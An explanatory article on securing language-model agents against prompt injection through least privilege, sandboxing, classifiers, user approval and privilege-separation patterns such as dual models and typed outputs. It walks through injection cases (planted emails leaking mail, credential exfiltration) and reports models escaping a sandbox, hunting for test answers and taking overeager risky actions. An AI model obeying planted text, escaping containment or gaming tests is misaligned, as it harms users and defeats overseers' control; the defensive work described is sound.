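# Restricted modes, least privilege and sandboxing for applications built on language models

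## What can go wrong when software acts on a language model's words?

Restricted modes, least privilege and sandboxing are ways of building software around a language model so that the model can do little damage when it goes wrong. A language model is a program that takes in text and predicts, piece by piece, what text comes next. By itself it only produces words, but applications built on it search mailboxes, send messages, edit files, run code and switch on household devices, and they use the model's output to decide what to do next. Many of them also give the model text that strangers wrote, such as emails, web pages and shared documents. A stranger can therefore sometimes steer the application, with all the access its user has, by writing something that the model will read.

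Security engineers met close relatives of this problem decades before language models existed, and some of the remedies date from the 1970s.

### From a reply to an action

In a chatbot with no access to anything, the application joins the developer's standing instructions and the user's question into one block of text, the prompt, and passes it to the model. If the user wants a summary of a web page, the application fetches the page and adds its text to the prompt.

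Tools need one more piece. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, described the common arrangement. The developer tells the model, in the prompt, that it can ask for an email search by writing a certain pattern. Ordinary code scans each reply for the pattern, pulls out the search terms, runs the search and puts the results into the next prompt. Willison, a software developer, wrote a simple version in a few dozen lines of Python. Typically the model writes its request in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data, giving the name of a function and its arguments, as NCC Group's *Analyzing Secure AI Design Principles* explains. A request to search a mailbox might look like this:

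`{"function": "search_email", "arguments": {"query": "Project A"}}`

This is a tool call. An agent is a program that repeatedly prompts the model for the next step, uses tools to carry it out and adds the result to the prompt. It stops when the model outputs a final answer instead of another tool call.

The surrounding software, not the model, acts on the mailbox. It does so because the model's reply matched a pattern, and a developer can write that software to refuse. Whatever a tool returns is added to the text from which the model produces its next reply, so an email that turns up in a search can affect the next tool call as well as the summary.

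### Instructions and data in one stream

To address this, developers use special tags to mark the role of each part of a prompt, so the user's words carry one tag and the text of a fetched web page carries another. But the tags are only one of several cues that affect which role a model assigns to a piece of text. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trained small classifiers on models' internal states to detect that role. Text written in the style of a user's message still registered mostly as the user's when it was tagged as tool output. Greater confusion also predicted more successful attacks. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

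Databases once had a similar weakness. Programs query them in a language called SQL, and for years many websites pasted whatever a visitor typed straight into the query, so a visitor could type a command and the database would run it. Parameterised queries fixed this, because with them the database engine can never interpret the visitor's input as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models have no such fix because a model does not separate data from instructions. It only predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) from all the tokens so far. David C concludes that, given how current models work, the problem may never be fully fixed. NCC Group, a security consultancy whose staff attack such systems for clients, takes the same view of the architecture.

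In a prompt injection attack, someone places instructions in text a model reads so that it does something its user or developer did not ask for. The term dates from 2022 and borrows from SQL injection. David C thinks this misleads people into expecting a similar fix.

### An assistant with a mailbox and a calendar

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) discusses an assistant that helps someone find information in their email and calendar and acts for them there. Suppose it has tools to search email, read the calendar, send messages and invitations, and move or delete messages. It runs with the user's own access. The user might ask for a project's status, tell it to notify regular collaborators about next week's holiday, or have it answer an email with the information the sender wants.

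The user asks, "What is the current status of Project A?" The application builds a prompt from the developer's instructions, the list of tools and the question. The model replies with the search call printed above. The application runs the search and gets six messages back, five from colleagues and one from outside the company. The search found the outside message because it mentions Project A, but the message also contains a request for the assistant to send the other project messages to an outside address. The application does not distinguish that request from the text around it, so it puts all six messages into the next prompt.

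The model then produces the next piece of text. Often this is the summary, but sometimes it is a call to the send function, with the outside address as the recipient and the colleagues' messages as the body. The application checks that the function exists, that the arguments have the right form, and that the user is allowed to send email. The call passes these checks, so the application sends the message. The confirmation goes into the prompt, the model writes its summary, and the user reads an accurate paragraph about Project A.

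The attacker never stole a password or broke into anything. Security engineers call the result exfiltration, which means sending private data to someone not entitled to it. It can be hard to spot afterwards because, as Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* points out, the log contains only a successful, authorised call.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues list leaking data as one of an attacker's goals, along with sending messages in the victim's name, for instance to get a coworker to approve something security-sensitive, and deleting or hiding an important message. The attacker may also corrupt an action that the user did request. If the user says "send today's schedule to my boss", a planted calendar entry can change what the boss reads. A defence that blocks every unrequested action would not stop this, because the user did ask for the email.

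An attacker can easily get text in front of the assistant, since anyone with the address can send an email, and calendars are open in much the same way. *Quarantined, but still on your calendar* (Zorz, 2026) reports a sharp rise in attacks that reach their targets through calendar invitations. Criminals have also begun to write for the assistant as well as for the person. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes findings from the security company Barracuda, including an invoice email with hidden instructions for the summarising model to add a fake urgent item that changed a supplier's payment details. Barracuda did not say how widespread its main sample was.

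Whether a model follows injected instructions varies a lot. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes a planted email, made to look like routine office correspondence, that outside researchers reported in 2025. The attack worked on ChatGPT in half of the test runs when the user asked for research across the day's mail. OpenAI adds that most of the attacks it knows of fail because the model refuses.

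### The confused deputy and least privilege

The assistant in the example had authority that the attacker lacked, and used it for the attacker's purpose. Such a program is called a confused deputy. The term comes from Hardy's 1988 essay *The Confused Deputy*, which describes a real incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. According to the essay, customers could run a compiler (a program that translates source code) and name a file to receive debugging output. The engineers had given the compiler permission to write to its own directory, where it kept usage statistics, but the billing records were also stored there. When a customer named the billing file as the place for the debugging output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

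Hardy explained that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and its own permission, and could not specify which one to use for a given write. The code was correct until somebody added the permission. The email assistant has much the same problem, but it is harder to fix. Engineers could rebuild the compiler to keep its two authorities separate, whereas a model mixes the user's words and the stranger's in one stream. David C therefore calls it an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises designers to reduce the risk and the impact instead of waiting for a cure.

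Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) includes least privilege among its eight design principles. Under this principle, programs and users "should operate using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The main reason given is that this limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to audit when someone misuses a privilege. An airline example elsewhere in the paper illustrates such a limit. A reservation agent can book and cancel seats for passengers whose names the agent can supply, but the airline might withhold the power to print a list of reservations, so that the right level of management reviews any request for a passenger list from a law enforcement agency.

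Under this rule, the mailbox assistant needs only a search tool to answer a question about Project A. If the application offers only that tool during the request, the planted sentence can still fool the model, but a call to the send function will fail. The rule is harder to apply when the user wants a reply to an email based on other recent emails, because that task requires both reading and sending. NCC Group therefore proposes basing privileges on what is in the prompt as well as on the task, so that a model is trusted only as much as whoever wrote the least trustworthy text it has just read.

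### Sources of harm, and two ways to reduce it

Anthropic counts three sources of harm: users, the model itself and outside attackers, who get most of the attention. Users cause some harm through malice or carelessness, for example by telling an agent to bypass a check they find annoying or to run a destructive command they do not understand. The model causes some harm unprompted. For example, Anthropic has seen its Claude models escape a sandbox (an enforced boundary around running code that limits the files, network and system functions it can reach) to finish a task, and search a project's history for the answers to a coding test. Anthropic has observed that more capable models make fewer plain errors but are better at finding workarounds that no one thought to forbid. Outside attackers use prompt injection as well as conventional attacks on the software around the model.

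Which of these matters most depends on the application. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that users gain nothing by attacking the email assistant, since it can do only what they can already do. But a restaurant's customer might try to get other customers' details out of its booking assistant. The sources can also overlap. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving a coding agent a prompt that looked like routine work but also told the agent to send out login credentials. The agent received this as an ordinary user request and sent the credentials in 24 of 25 runs.

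A designer can make bad decisions less likely by training the model, instructing it carefully and filtering what it reads. The designer can also limit what a bad decision can do. This means reducing the blast radius, which is the most damage a component could do if an attacker fully controlled it. David C suggests estimating the blast radius by imagining that the attacker has been handed the tools directly. With the email assistant's tools, a stranger could read the whole mailbox and calendar, write to anyone as the user, and delete the evidence.

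Anthropic reports that training and safeguards have made failures rarer, but that the potential damage from a failure has grown as agents get more access. The company now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services, something it would have refused to do a year earlier.

The second approach works even when nobody knows who or what caused the bad decision. If a password never enters the sandbox, no careless user, overeager model or attacker can get it out. Anthropic says that defences inside the model shape only what an agent tends to do. OpenAI makes a similar argument by comparison with customer service, where a company expects callers to deceive its staff sometimes, so its payment system caps the refunds each employee can give. In a restricted mode, the surrounding software likewise removes the model's power to act, rather than relying on the model's judgement.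 Beurer-Kellner and colleagues state the strictest version as a design rule that once an agent has taken in untrusted text (anything that someone other than its user or developer could have written), that text must be unable to trigger any consequential action.

### Measuring safety and usefulness

An assistant with no tools is very safe but of little use, so any test of a defence needs two numbers. Attack success rate is the share of test attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. Utility is the share of ordinary tasks the system still completes with the defence in place.

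*AgentDojo* (2024), a widely used test environment, makes both precise. It pairs ordinary user tasks with planted instructions and counts the pairs in which the attacker's goal is achieved. It measures utility twice, once with no attack present and once under attack, where the agent has to finish the user's task without harmful side effects. The second figure matters because a planted instruction can derail the user's task without achieving the attacker's goal. One of AgentDojo's four settings is a workspace with email, a calendar and stored files, much like that of the assistant above. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), the full set has over 900 pairs, and ordinary code, rather than a second language model, determines each result by inspecting the simulated world afterwards, for instance to see whether an email was sent.

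Suppose a hypothetical test combines each of 20 user tasks with each of 5 planted instructions, making 100 pairs, and the attacker succeeds in 12 of them. The attack success rate is 12%. If the developer then removes the send tool, and every attack relied on sending, the rate drops to zero. But if 6 of the 20 tasks also needed the tool, utility can be no higher than 70%. Whether removing the tool is worthwhile depends on the damage the attacks would have done. The attack success rate doesn't measure that damage, since a leaked lunch appointment and a leaked mailbox each count as one success.

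## Why not rely on the model, a filter or the user to stop bad instructions?

A developer can try to lower the attack success rate without removing any tools. Training can make the model less likely to follow planted instructions, a second program can screen what the model reads and does, and the user can approve each risky step. Anthropic uses all three in its coding agent, Claude Code. They help a good deal, but each depends on a judgement that is sometimes wrong, and an attacker can search for those errors.

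### Training the model to resist

Developers train a model against prompt injection by giving it examples of attacks and rewarding it for carrying on with the user's task. A model trained on a fixed collection of old attacks may resist only those. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a separate model, trained through self-play to find new attacks so that OpenAI can fix the weaknesses they expose before a wider release.

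Models have quickly become better at resisting prompt injection. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that a single strong attack got past that model 4.7% of the time in a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. In May 2026 Anthropic put the figure for Claude Opus 4.7 at about 0.1% on Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark. It rose to 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts, in which the attacker knows something about the defence and revises the attack after each failure.

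Anthropic has since retired that benchmark because its models scored too close to perfect to be compared. In the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 (a safety report issued with the model), Anthropic used a more varied set of 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, chosen because they worked on several models. Attackers succeeded against Opus 5 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time with 15. The figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were 3.1% and 20.0%. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt injection test.

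### What repeated tries do to a small number

An attack that works once in a thousand tries may sound harmless, but an attacker can usually send more than one email. Suppose each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent. All n tries then fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.1% and n = 100, this gives 1 − 0.999^100, or 9.5%.

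The measured figure for Opus 4.7 was 5–6%, lower than the formula predicts, and the gap is wider for other models. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the formula predicts 38% within 15 tries, but the measured figure was 20.0%. For Opus 4.5, it predicts 99% within 100 tries, but The Decoder reports 63%.

In practice, attack attempts aren't independent, mainly because some situations are much easier to attack than others. Anthropic's system card describes a test in which Opus 5 operated a computer through its screen. An automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios, and 0.54% of them succeeded, or about 15 out of 2,800. All the successes were in the same scenario. Independent attempts with the same average success rate would have succeeded at least once in about nine of the 14 scenarios. An attack can therefore work fairly often in one situation even when its average success rate is low.

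Adaptation has the opposite effect, since an attacker who learns from each failure makes better attempts later. The attacker may also run out of tries. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know the details of the system, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. The formula is therefore only a rough guide.

It also leaves out attacks on many people at once. If a message has a 0.1% chance of working on each of a million assistants, it will work on 1,000 of them on average, whether or not the outcomes are independent.

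### Screening text and actions

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that screens at two points. A probe scans tool results, such as files and web pages, before the model receives them. If a result looks like an injection attempt, the probe adds a warning to treat the text as suspect and keep to the user's request. A second model, the action classifier, reviews the agent's tool calls before they run. Some calls skip this review, including file reads and edits inside the project folder, which the user can check and undo later.

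The action classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the tool results so that planted text can't reach the classifier, and the agent's own explanations so that they can't lead it to a bad decision. The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that errs towards blocking, then reasons at length about only the calls it flagged. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, this second pass cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4%, though it also let through more of the dangerous actions.

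Anthropic also ran the classifier on 52 real cases of overeager behaviour, where Claude tried something risky that went beyond the user's request. It missed 17% of them, which matches the catch rate of about 83% that Anthropic quoted in May. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

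The classifier has improved since. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a two-week exercise in which Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo withheld some of the attacks, so Anthropic could not have tuned the classifier to those.

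### Twelve published defences under adaptive attack

The best-known evidence against relying on these methods comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), whose team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The paper examined 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Some were meant to stop prompt injection and others to stop jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make a model break its developer's rules. The original tests had mostly replayed fixed collections of known attacks or run general-purpose attack programs not adapted to the defence.

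Nasr and colleagues instead used programs that propose an attack, score the result and revise the attack, and ran a competition with over 500 human participants. For each defence, they picked the method they thought most likely to work. They assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all.

Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Against MetaSecAlign, which trains the model on examples of attacks, the success rate rose from a reported 2% with AgentDojo's fixed attacks to 96%. Against two defences that only reword or mark up the prompt, it rose from as little as 1% to above 95%. Three of the four text detectors failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth, PIGuard, failed 71% of the time. Many of the successful texts contained nothing obviously harmful, so a detector strict enough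 to stop them would also block a lot of legitimate text. On a selected subset of cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while at least one human participant succeeded in every case.

These numbers undermine the near-zero figures in the original papers. They don't measure how often an ordinary criminal would succeed, and they can't be used to rank the defences because the tests differed between them. Nasr and colleagues still think detectors are worth having because they are easy to deploy and block unsophisticated attacks.

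Developers have largely accepted the criticism of the old tests. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 cites the study and reports adaptive tests with much lower success rates. In coding tasks, with 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, and at least one succeeded in 13 of the scenarios. With the probe switched on, 0.18% of attempts succeeded, and at least one succeeded in four scenarios. But Anthropic had optimised the attacker against earlier models, so the test was easier for Opus 5 than one with an attacker tuned to it. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern for jailbreaks on three recent Anthropic models. Fixed attacks that disguise a request almost always failed, and most of the successful attacks were adaptive.

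The boldest claim for the combined system came in August 2026, from tests that Anthropic commissioned. Trajectory Labs ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each against three Claude models in auto mode, and no attack succeeded. But these attacks too had been tuned to an older model, and only 0.09% succeeded with the safeguards off, so the filters had almost nothing to stop. The browser tests in the Opus 5 system card are better evidence for the filters. Attacks succeeded at least once against Claude Mythos 5 in 71 of 129 scenarios without safeguards, and in none with auto mode on.

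Within weeks of the August announcement, the security researcher Johann Rehberger got harmful code past auto mode. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that this worked in three or four runs out of five, depending on the set-up, which is too small a sample for a general estimate. Willison (2026) noted, after a reader's correction, that the model never obeyed a planted instruction. The danger was in the agent's working environment, so a test made up of planted instructions would not have covered it. Rehberger recommends running unattended agents in a sandbox with restricted network access, and Willison endorses this advice.

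### Asking the user

In manual mode, Claude Code asks for the user's approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's documentation. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that users approved about 93% of these requests, and by August the figure was 97%. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

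A controlled experiment that Anthropic reported in August gives better evidence. A research company gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, whereas the action classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests, a decline engineers call approval fatigue. Real users may refuse more often because they are working on their own projects and have more to lose, but that difference explains the decline less easily.

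According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Users should pay more attention to permission requests when there are fewer of them, and Anthropic cut the number by 84% when it put a sandbox around the agent. But users also need to understand what they are approving. An office worker using an agent to sort files often can't read a shell command, as a programmer usually can, and so gains little from being asked about one.

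Willison (2026) accepts that the classifier is better than constant requests for approval. But he points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have run, and he wants more independent confirmation of the results on prompt injection.

### When the user pastes in the attack

An internal exercise at Anthropic got past all of these defences at once. An employee received an email that looked like a colleague's request for help and pasted the disguised prompt it contained into Claude, which sent out login credentials in 24 of 25 runs.

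Training teaches a model to follow the user and to distrust instructions in tool results, but here the harmful instruction was in the user's own message. A probe that scans tool results would have found nothing suspicious. A classifier that compares each action with the user's request would have found a match, because the request included sending the file. The employee was no safeguard either, having been persuaded that the task was routine. Anthropic says that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same.

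Anthropic concludes that only limits outside the model are reliable in this situation. The agent should have no access to the credentials file, and egress control (a rule on what network traffic may leave) should block the transfer whatever the user seems to want. The company has since added a category of actions, including exfiltration, that the classifier is designed never to approve, even at the user's request. The decision no longer depends on the user's intent, but the classifier still has to recognise exfiltration.

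Anthropic staff later shared the working prompt in the company's chat system to discuss it, and someone pointed out that some internal agents read those messages. The staff then added a unique marker to the thread so that they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

### Judging the use of a permitted tool

The case for the softer defences is that a hard limit can remove or narrow a tool, but often can't block only its bad uses. In one incident at Anthropic, a user told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched the company's computing cluster, chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it could have belonged to someone else. The task required permission to delete jobs, so the mistake was in the choice of job.

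In another case, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier stopped it. A network rule could block such a site, but programmers often need it for legitimate work, and the same kind of upload can be routine or a serious leak depending on who can see the destination. Similarly, if the mailbox assistant's job is to answer email, the developer can restrict whom it writes to, but someone or something still has to judge whether a reply gives away too much.

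Hard limits also take work to maintain. Anthropic notes that a sandbox must be configured for each new capability, and that tasks needing the network or the rest of the user's machine break its isolation. The classifier can cover some of these gaps, but Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

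## How can the part that reads untrusted text be left unable to act?

The planted email about Project A worked because the same model read the stranger's message and chose the next tool call. A designer can give those two jobs to different parts of the application. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues base all their designs on the rule that untrusted text must be unable to trigger consequential actions. At a minimum, a model that has read such text must not have tools that could leak or alter anything important. Its output must also be harmless to whoever or whatever receives it next, which might be another model or a user who clicks on links.

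They doubt that a general-purpose agent can meet this standard while agents and their defences both depend on current language models. They instead describe six patterns for narrower agents that could meet it. Each pattern makes an agent less able to handle arbitrary requests and still leaves something an attacker can change.

### Choosing the actions before reading anything

The strictest pattern is the action selector, in which the model only matches the user's request to an action on a list written by the developer. The software then runs that action without returning the result to the model. For example, a customer service chatbot might only be able to fetch a link to the customer's last order or point to the page for changing a password. Text from third parties can't affect the choice because the model never sees any. A malicious user can still choose any action on the list, so every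 action must be safe for such a user to run. The developer also has to foresee every request the application should handle.

The plan-then-execute pattern is looser. It lets the model see what its tools return, but the model must commit to a list of tool calls before it sees any results, and the software blocks any others. For "send today's schedule to my boss", the plan has two calls, one to read today's calendar and one to email a fixed address. Instructions planted in a calendar entry can't add a call or redirect the email, but they can still change the body of the email.

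The plan protects more when the model can fill in more of it at the start. If the user wants to tell regular collaborators about a holiday, the assistant has to work out who they are from recent meetings. The plan must then allow an unknown number of emails to recipients who will be chosen using calendar data.

### A separate reader for each document

Suppose a user asks an agent to send this month's invoices to the accounts department. If the agent reads every file in one prompt, an instruction in one file could make it send the others to an attacker. In the map-reduce pattern, named after a method of splitting large computations across many machines, the software starts a separate model for each file. That model has no tools and answers only whether the file is an invoice (the map step). Ordinary code or another model then collects the answers and sends the email (the reduce step).

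An attacker can get a malicious file included, but that file can't affect how the software treats any other file. The attacker could have got the same result by writing a convincing invoice. For the protection to hold, a model in the reduce step must attach the files without reading them, because a malicious file among them may still contain instructions.

The same pattern suits a tool that summarises product reviews. A separate model reads each review and ticks fixed categories such as "good price" or "easy to use", and code adds up the ticks. A planted review can get every category ticked for its own product, as a glowing review would anyway, but it can't make the summary disparage a competitor's product.

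### Two models and an opaque variable

Willison had proposed the more general design in 2023. A privileged model takes the user's requests and can call tools, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text and can't call any. Ordinary software, which he calls the controller, runs the tools, calls both models and stores the results. The privileged model handles stored text through opaque variables, names it can pass along without seeing the text they stand for.

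With this design, the question "What is the current status of Project A?" leads to three steps:

```
$VAR1 = search_email("Project A")
$VAR2 = quarantined_model("Summarise the project's status", $VAR1)
show_user($VAR2)
```

The privileged model writes these lines one at a time. After the first, the controller runs the search, stores the six messages as `$VAR1` and sends the privileged model only a notice that the search has finished. After the second, the controller pastes the messages into a prompt for the quarantined model. That model may well follow the outsider's planted request and output a valid call to the send function. But the controller doesn't look for tool calls in this output. It stores the output as text in `$VAR2`, so the call doesn't run and the user sees a strange summary.

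The attacker can therefore no longer get the email sent, but can still change what the summary says about the project. Links in the summary are another risk, because the controller displays the text unchanged.

The assistant is harder to protect when the user asks it to answer an email by looking up what the sender wants to know in other recent messages. The quarantined model reads the request, writes the search terms, reads the results and drafts the answer, and the controller sends it. If the sender is an attacker, the email can ask for far more than the user would agree to share, and private messages can end up in the reply even though the privileged model chose every step correctly. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that the draft can also carry data in invisible characters, so a user who checks it carefully may miss the leak. The quarantined model can only leak what it has seen, so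 the designer also has to limit which messages the search may return.

Willison called his proposal "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use. Every new feature is also another chance to pass untrusted text to the privileged model by mistake, and one such mistake is enough to defeat the protection. *L3M* (2026), which describes a runtime for agents with formally proved limits on their authority, includes a quarantined reader with the caveat that it helps only if the agent doesn't also fetch the page itself and take in the planted instruction that way.

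### Writing the whole plan as a program

In the code-then-execute pattern, the privileged model writes a complete program before any of it runs. The program can call tools, repeat a step for every message in a folder, and hand text to quarantined models. Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) is the best-known system of this type. An attacker can't change the program but can change the values that pass through it, such as the text of an email. According to *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026), CaMeL therefore also records where each value came from and who may receive it, and checks that record before each tool call.

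Untrusted text can still reach the planning model when tool results are hidden from it. One of two other routes that Girrens and Wang describe is through the tools' names and descriptions, which normally go into the planner's prompt and which a third party may have written. A system called ACE addresses this by planning with imaginary tools, inferred from the user's request alone, and then matching them to installed tools. Sometimes nothing matches and the task fails.

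The other is memory. If an agent stores an invoice on Monday and the user asks it on Tuesday to pay "the invoice we discussed yesterday", a planner that rereads the invoice can be attacked through its text. Girrens and Wang's own system, SPA, shows the planner only a description of what each stored item is, and fetches the contents when the finished plan runs. When a later request needed a stored result, SPA retrieved it 95.4% of the time with its security checks off and 89.9% with them on.

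The main drawback of planning everything first is that the agent can't revise its plan as it learns more. In *Twin Agent*, Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) point out that someone debugging software has to run the code, look at what fails and form a new theory, which a plan written beforehand can't include. When they ran CaMeL on AgentDojo with Gemini 2.5 Flash, attack success fell from 41.5% to zero, but utility also fell, from 61.9% to 30.9%. A little of that loss came from their cutting CaMeL's limit on retries of a failed program from ten to three. CaMeL's developers had reported utility of about 35%.

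### Deleting the user's prompt

All of this assumes that the user's prompt is safe, which it isn't if the user is malicious or has pasted in text from an attacker's website. The context-minimisation pattern reduces that risk by deleting the prompt once it is no longer needed. Suppose a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds an instruction to offer a huge discount. The model turns the message into a database query for current offers. The software then removes the message, and the model writes its answer from the query's results. The discount instruction is gone by the time the model writes the quote, but the customer can still influence which query runs.

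An instruction planted in untrusted text can remain in what the model keeps after that text is deleted. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a medical chatbot that summarises a patient's symptoms for a doctor and then puts the doctor's diagnosis into plain language. If the software deletes the patient's message but keeps the summary, the summary may repeat the planted instruction. They suggest either deleting the summary too, though the explanation then can't refer to anything the patient said, or restricting the summary to a format with no free text.

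### Several designs for one file assistant

Many jobs allow more than one of these patterns. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues compare them for an assistant that finds and organises files, which a user might ask to move every tax-related PDF into one folder. They assume that an attacker controls the contents or the name of at least one file.

A model with an ordinary command line can do nearly everything the user wants, but it can also carry out nearly any instruction in a planted file. Asking the user to confirm each command helps little, since most users can't understand the commands. An action selector with a fixed set of commands is safe, but it can't open a document and judge whether it is about tax, which was the reason for using a model.

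In a plan-then-execute design, the plan has to fix the folders as well as the commands. If it fixes only the commands "find" and "move", which sound harmless, the agent can still find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

The preferred design combines map-reduce with the dual-model pattern. A controlling model sends each file to its own quarantined model, which returns either a yes or no or one of a few categories. The controlling model then moves the files without seeing their contents. At worst, a malicious file ends up in the wrong place.

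Some requests are harder to split this way. The same assistant is supposed to identify the songs in a music folder and rename each file by artist and title. No fixed list could cover those names. The controlling model could pass each one as an opaque variable, but the untrusted text would then become a file name, and the next agent to list the folder would read it.

### When the next step depends on what the text says

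An opaque variable doesn't help when the privileged model must know what the text says before it can choose a step. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) calls a task data-independent if a single sequence of tool calls and a single final response would complete it whatever the stored data contained, and data-dependent otherwise. In AgentDojo, 5% of the office tasks and 10% of the travel tasks are data-dependent, compared with 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the tasks for the messaging app Slack. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect an email assistant to lose little usefulness from a fixed plan. The office figure supports this expectation, but a banking assistant would lose much more usefulness.

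A typical data-dependent request is to check the latest three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if there is one. In FIDES, the system described in the information-flow paper, the privileged model sends the quarantined model a question that permits only yes or no. The software enforces this with constrained decoding, which restricts a model's output to a given format. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date, time and participants into an opaque variable, which the privileged model passes to the calendar tool. An attacker can invent a meeting and choose its details, but the only information from the emails that reaches the privileged model is a single yes or no.

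Willison's proposal had already made an exception for answers from a fixed set of categories, which the controller can check before passing them on. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) turned this exception into a general method. The quarantined model may send the privileged model integers, decimal numbers, yes/no values and choices from a list that the developer has checked. It can pass free text only as an opaque variable. A message may combine several of these values, and the developer designs its format for each application.

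### How much a typed answer can carry

A bit is the amount of information in one yes-or-no answer, and a choice among n options carries at most log₂ n bits. The quarantined reader in *L3M* answers a question with yes, no or unclear, and the software treats a failure, a timeout or any other reply as unclear. Each call therefore passes on at most log₂ 3 bits, or about 1.6, provided the timing of the call reveals nothing.

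Jacob and colleagues tested a scheduling agent on simulated calendars with one-hour slots from 8 am to 5 pm, seven days a week. That makes 9 × 7 = 63 slots, so a single proposed slot gives the privileged model just under 6 bits of information (log₂ 63), far too little for an instruction. But the quarantined model sends a list of slots. Five slots carry about 30 bits, and a hundred would carry about 600, enough for a sentence. Jacob and colleagues cap the length of lists to prevent what they call decoding attacks, in which a series of harmless values would presumably spell out a message.

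The same arithmetic applies to a single long integer. Each decimal digit carries about 3.3 bits, so an integer of about 240 digits can hold 800 bits, or 100 characters of ordinary text. The paper's list of permitted types allows integers of any length.

Jacob and colleagues argue that an integer can't contain a command because a command needs free text. This is reasonable, because a model would have to decode the number and then obey the result, and nothing in their experiments suggests that one would. But it is still an assumption about how models behave. An integer or decimal without a range is therefore less safe than a yes or no, whose size limits what it can carry however the model behaves. Developers can easily fix this by declaring a minimum and a maximum for each number, as Jacob and colleagues do for the scores given to product reviews, which run from 0 to 10 and carry about 3.5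 bits each. Line numbers and file numbers have natural limits that the software could check.

### Three experiments with typed answers

Jacob and colleagues built an ordinary agent and a protected one for each of three jobs in which the privileged model must take account of untrusted text. The shopping and scheduling agents used GPT-4o, and the bug-fixing agents used the newer GPT-5.2.

| Job | Attack success, ordinary → protected | Utility, ordinary → protected |
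|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 31.7% → 0% | 21.8% → 22.4% |
| Scheduling a meeting | 63.0% → 0% | 90.0% → 91.0% |
| Fixing bugs | 98.9% → 0% | 68.3% → 45.0% |

For each of 500 requests, the shopping agent had to buy a matching product on a simulated website, where one review of the right product told the agent to leave the page. In the protected version, a quarantined model turns each review into two scores, for how strongly it supports the product and how relevant it is. The privileged model sees the median of each score and the number of reviews. One dishonest review among many hardly changes the medians. The gain in utility is three requests out of 500 and is probably noise.

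The scheduling test used 100 pairs of people. For each pair, the agent exchanged emails with a simulated colleague, and the attacker tried to make it reveal private calendar entries. The privileged model received only the proposed slots, and the meeting description went into the calendar as an opaque variable. Utility barely changed because the privileged model needed little besides the times.

Bug fixing is different because a bug report may describe what the program did, what it should have done and an example that triggers the fault. The protected agent gets a category from a list of about 50, such as "logic flaw", an estimate of the size of the repair, and the files and line numbers that look relevant. These indicate roughly where to look but not what the person who reported the bug was complaining about.

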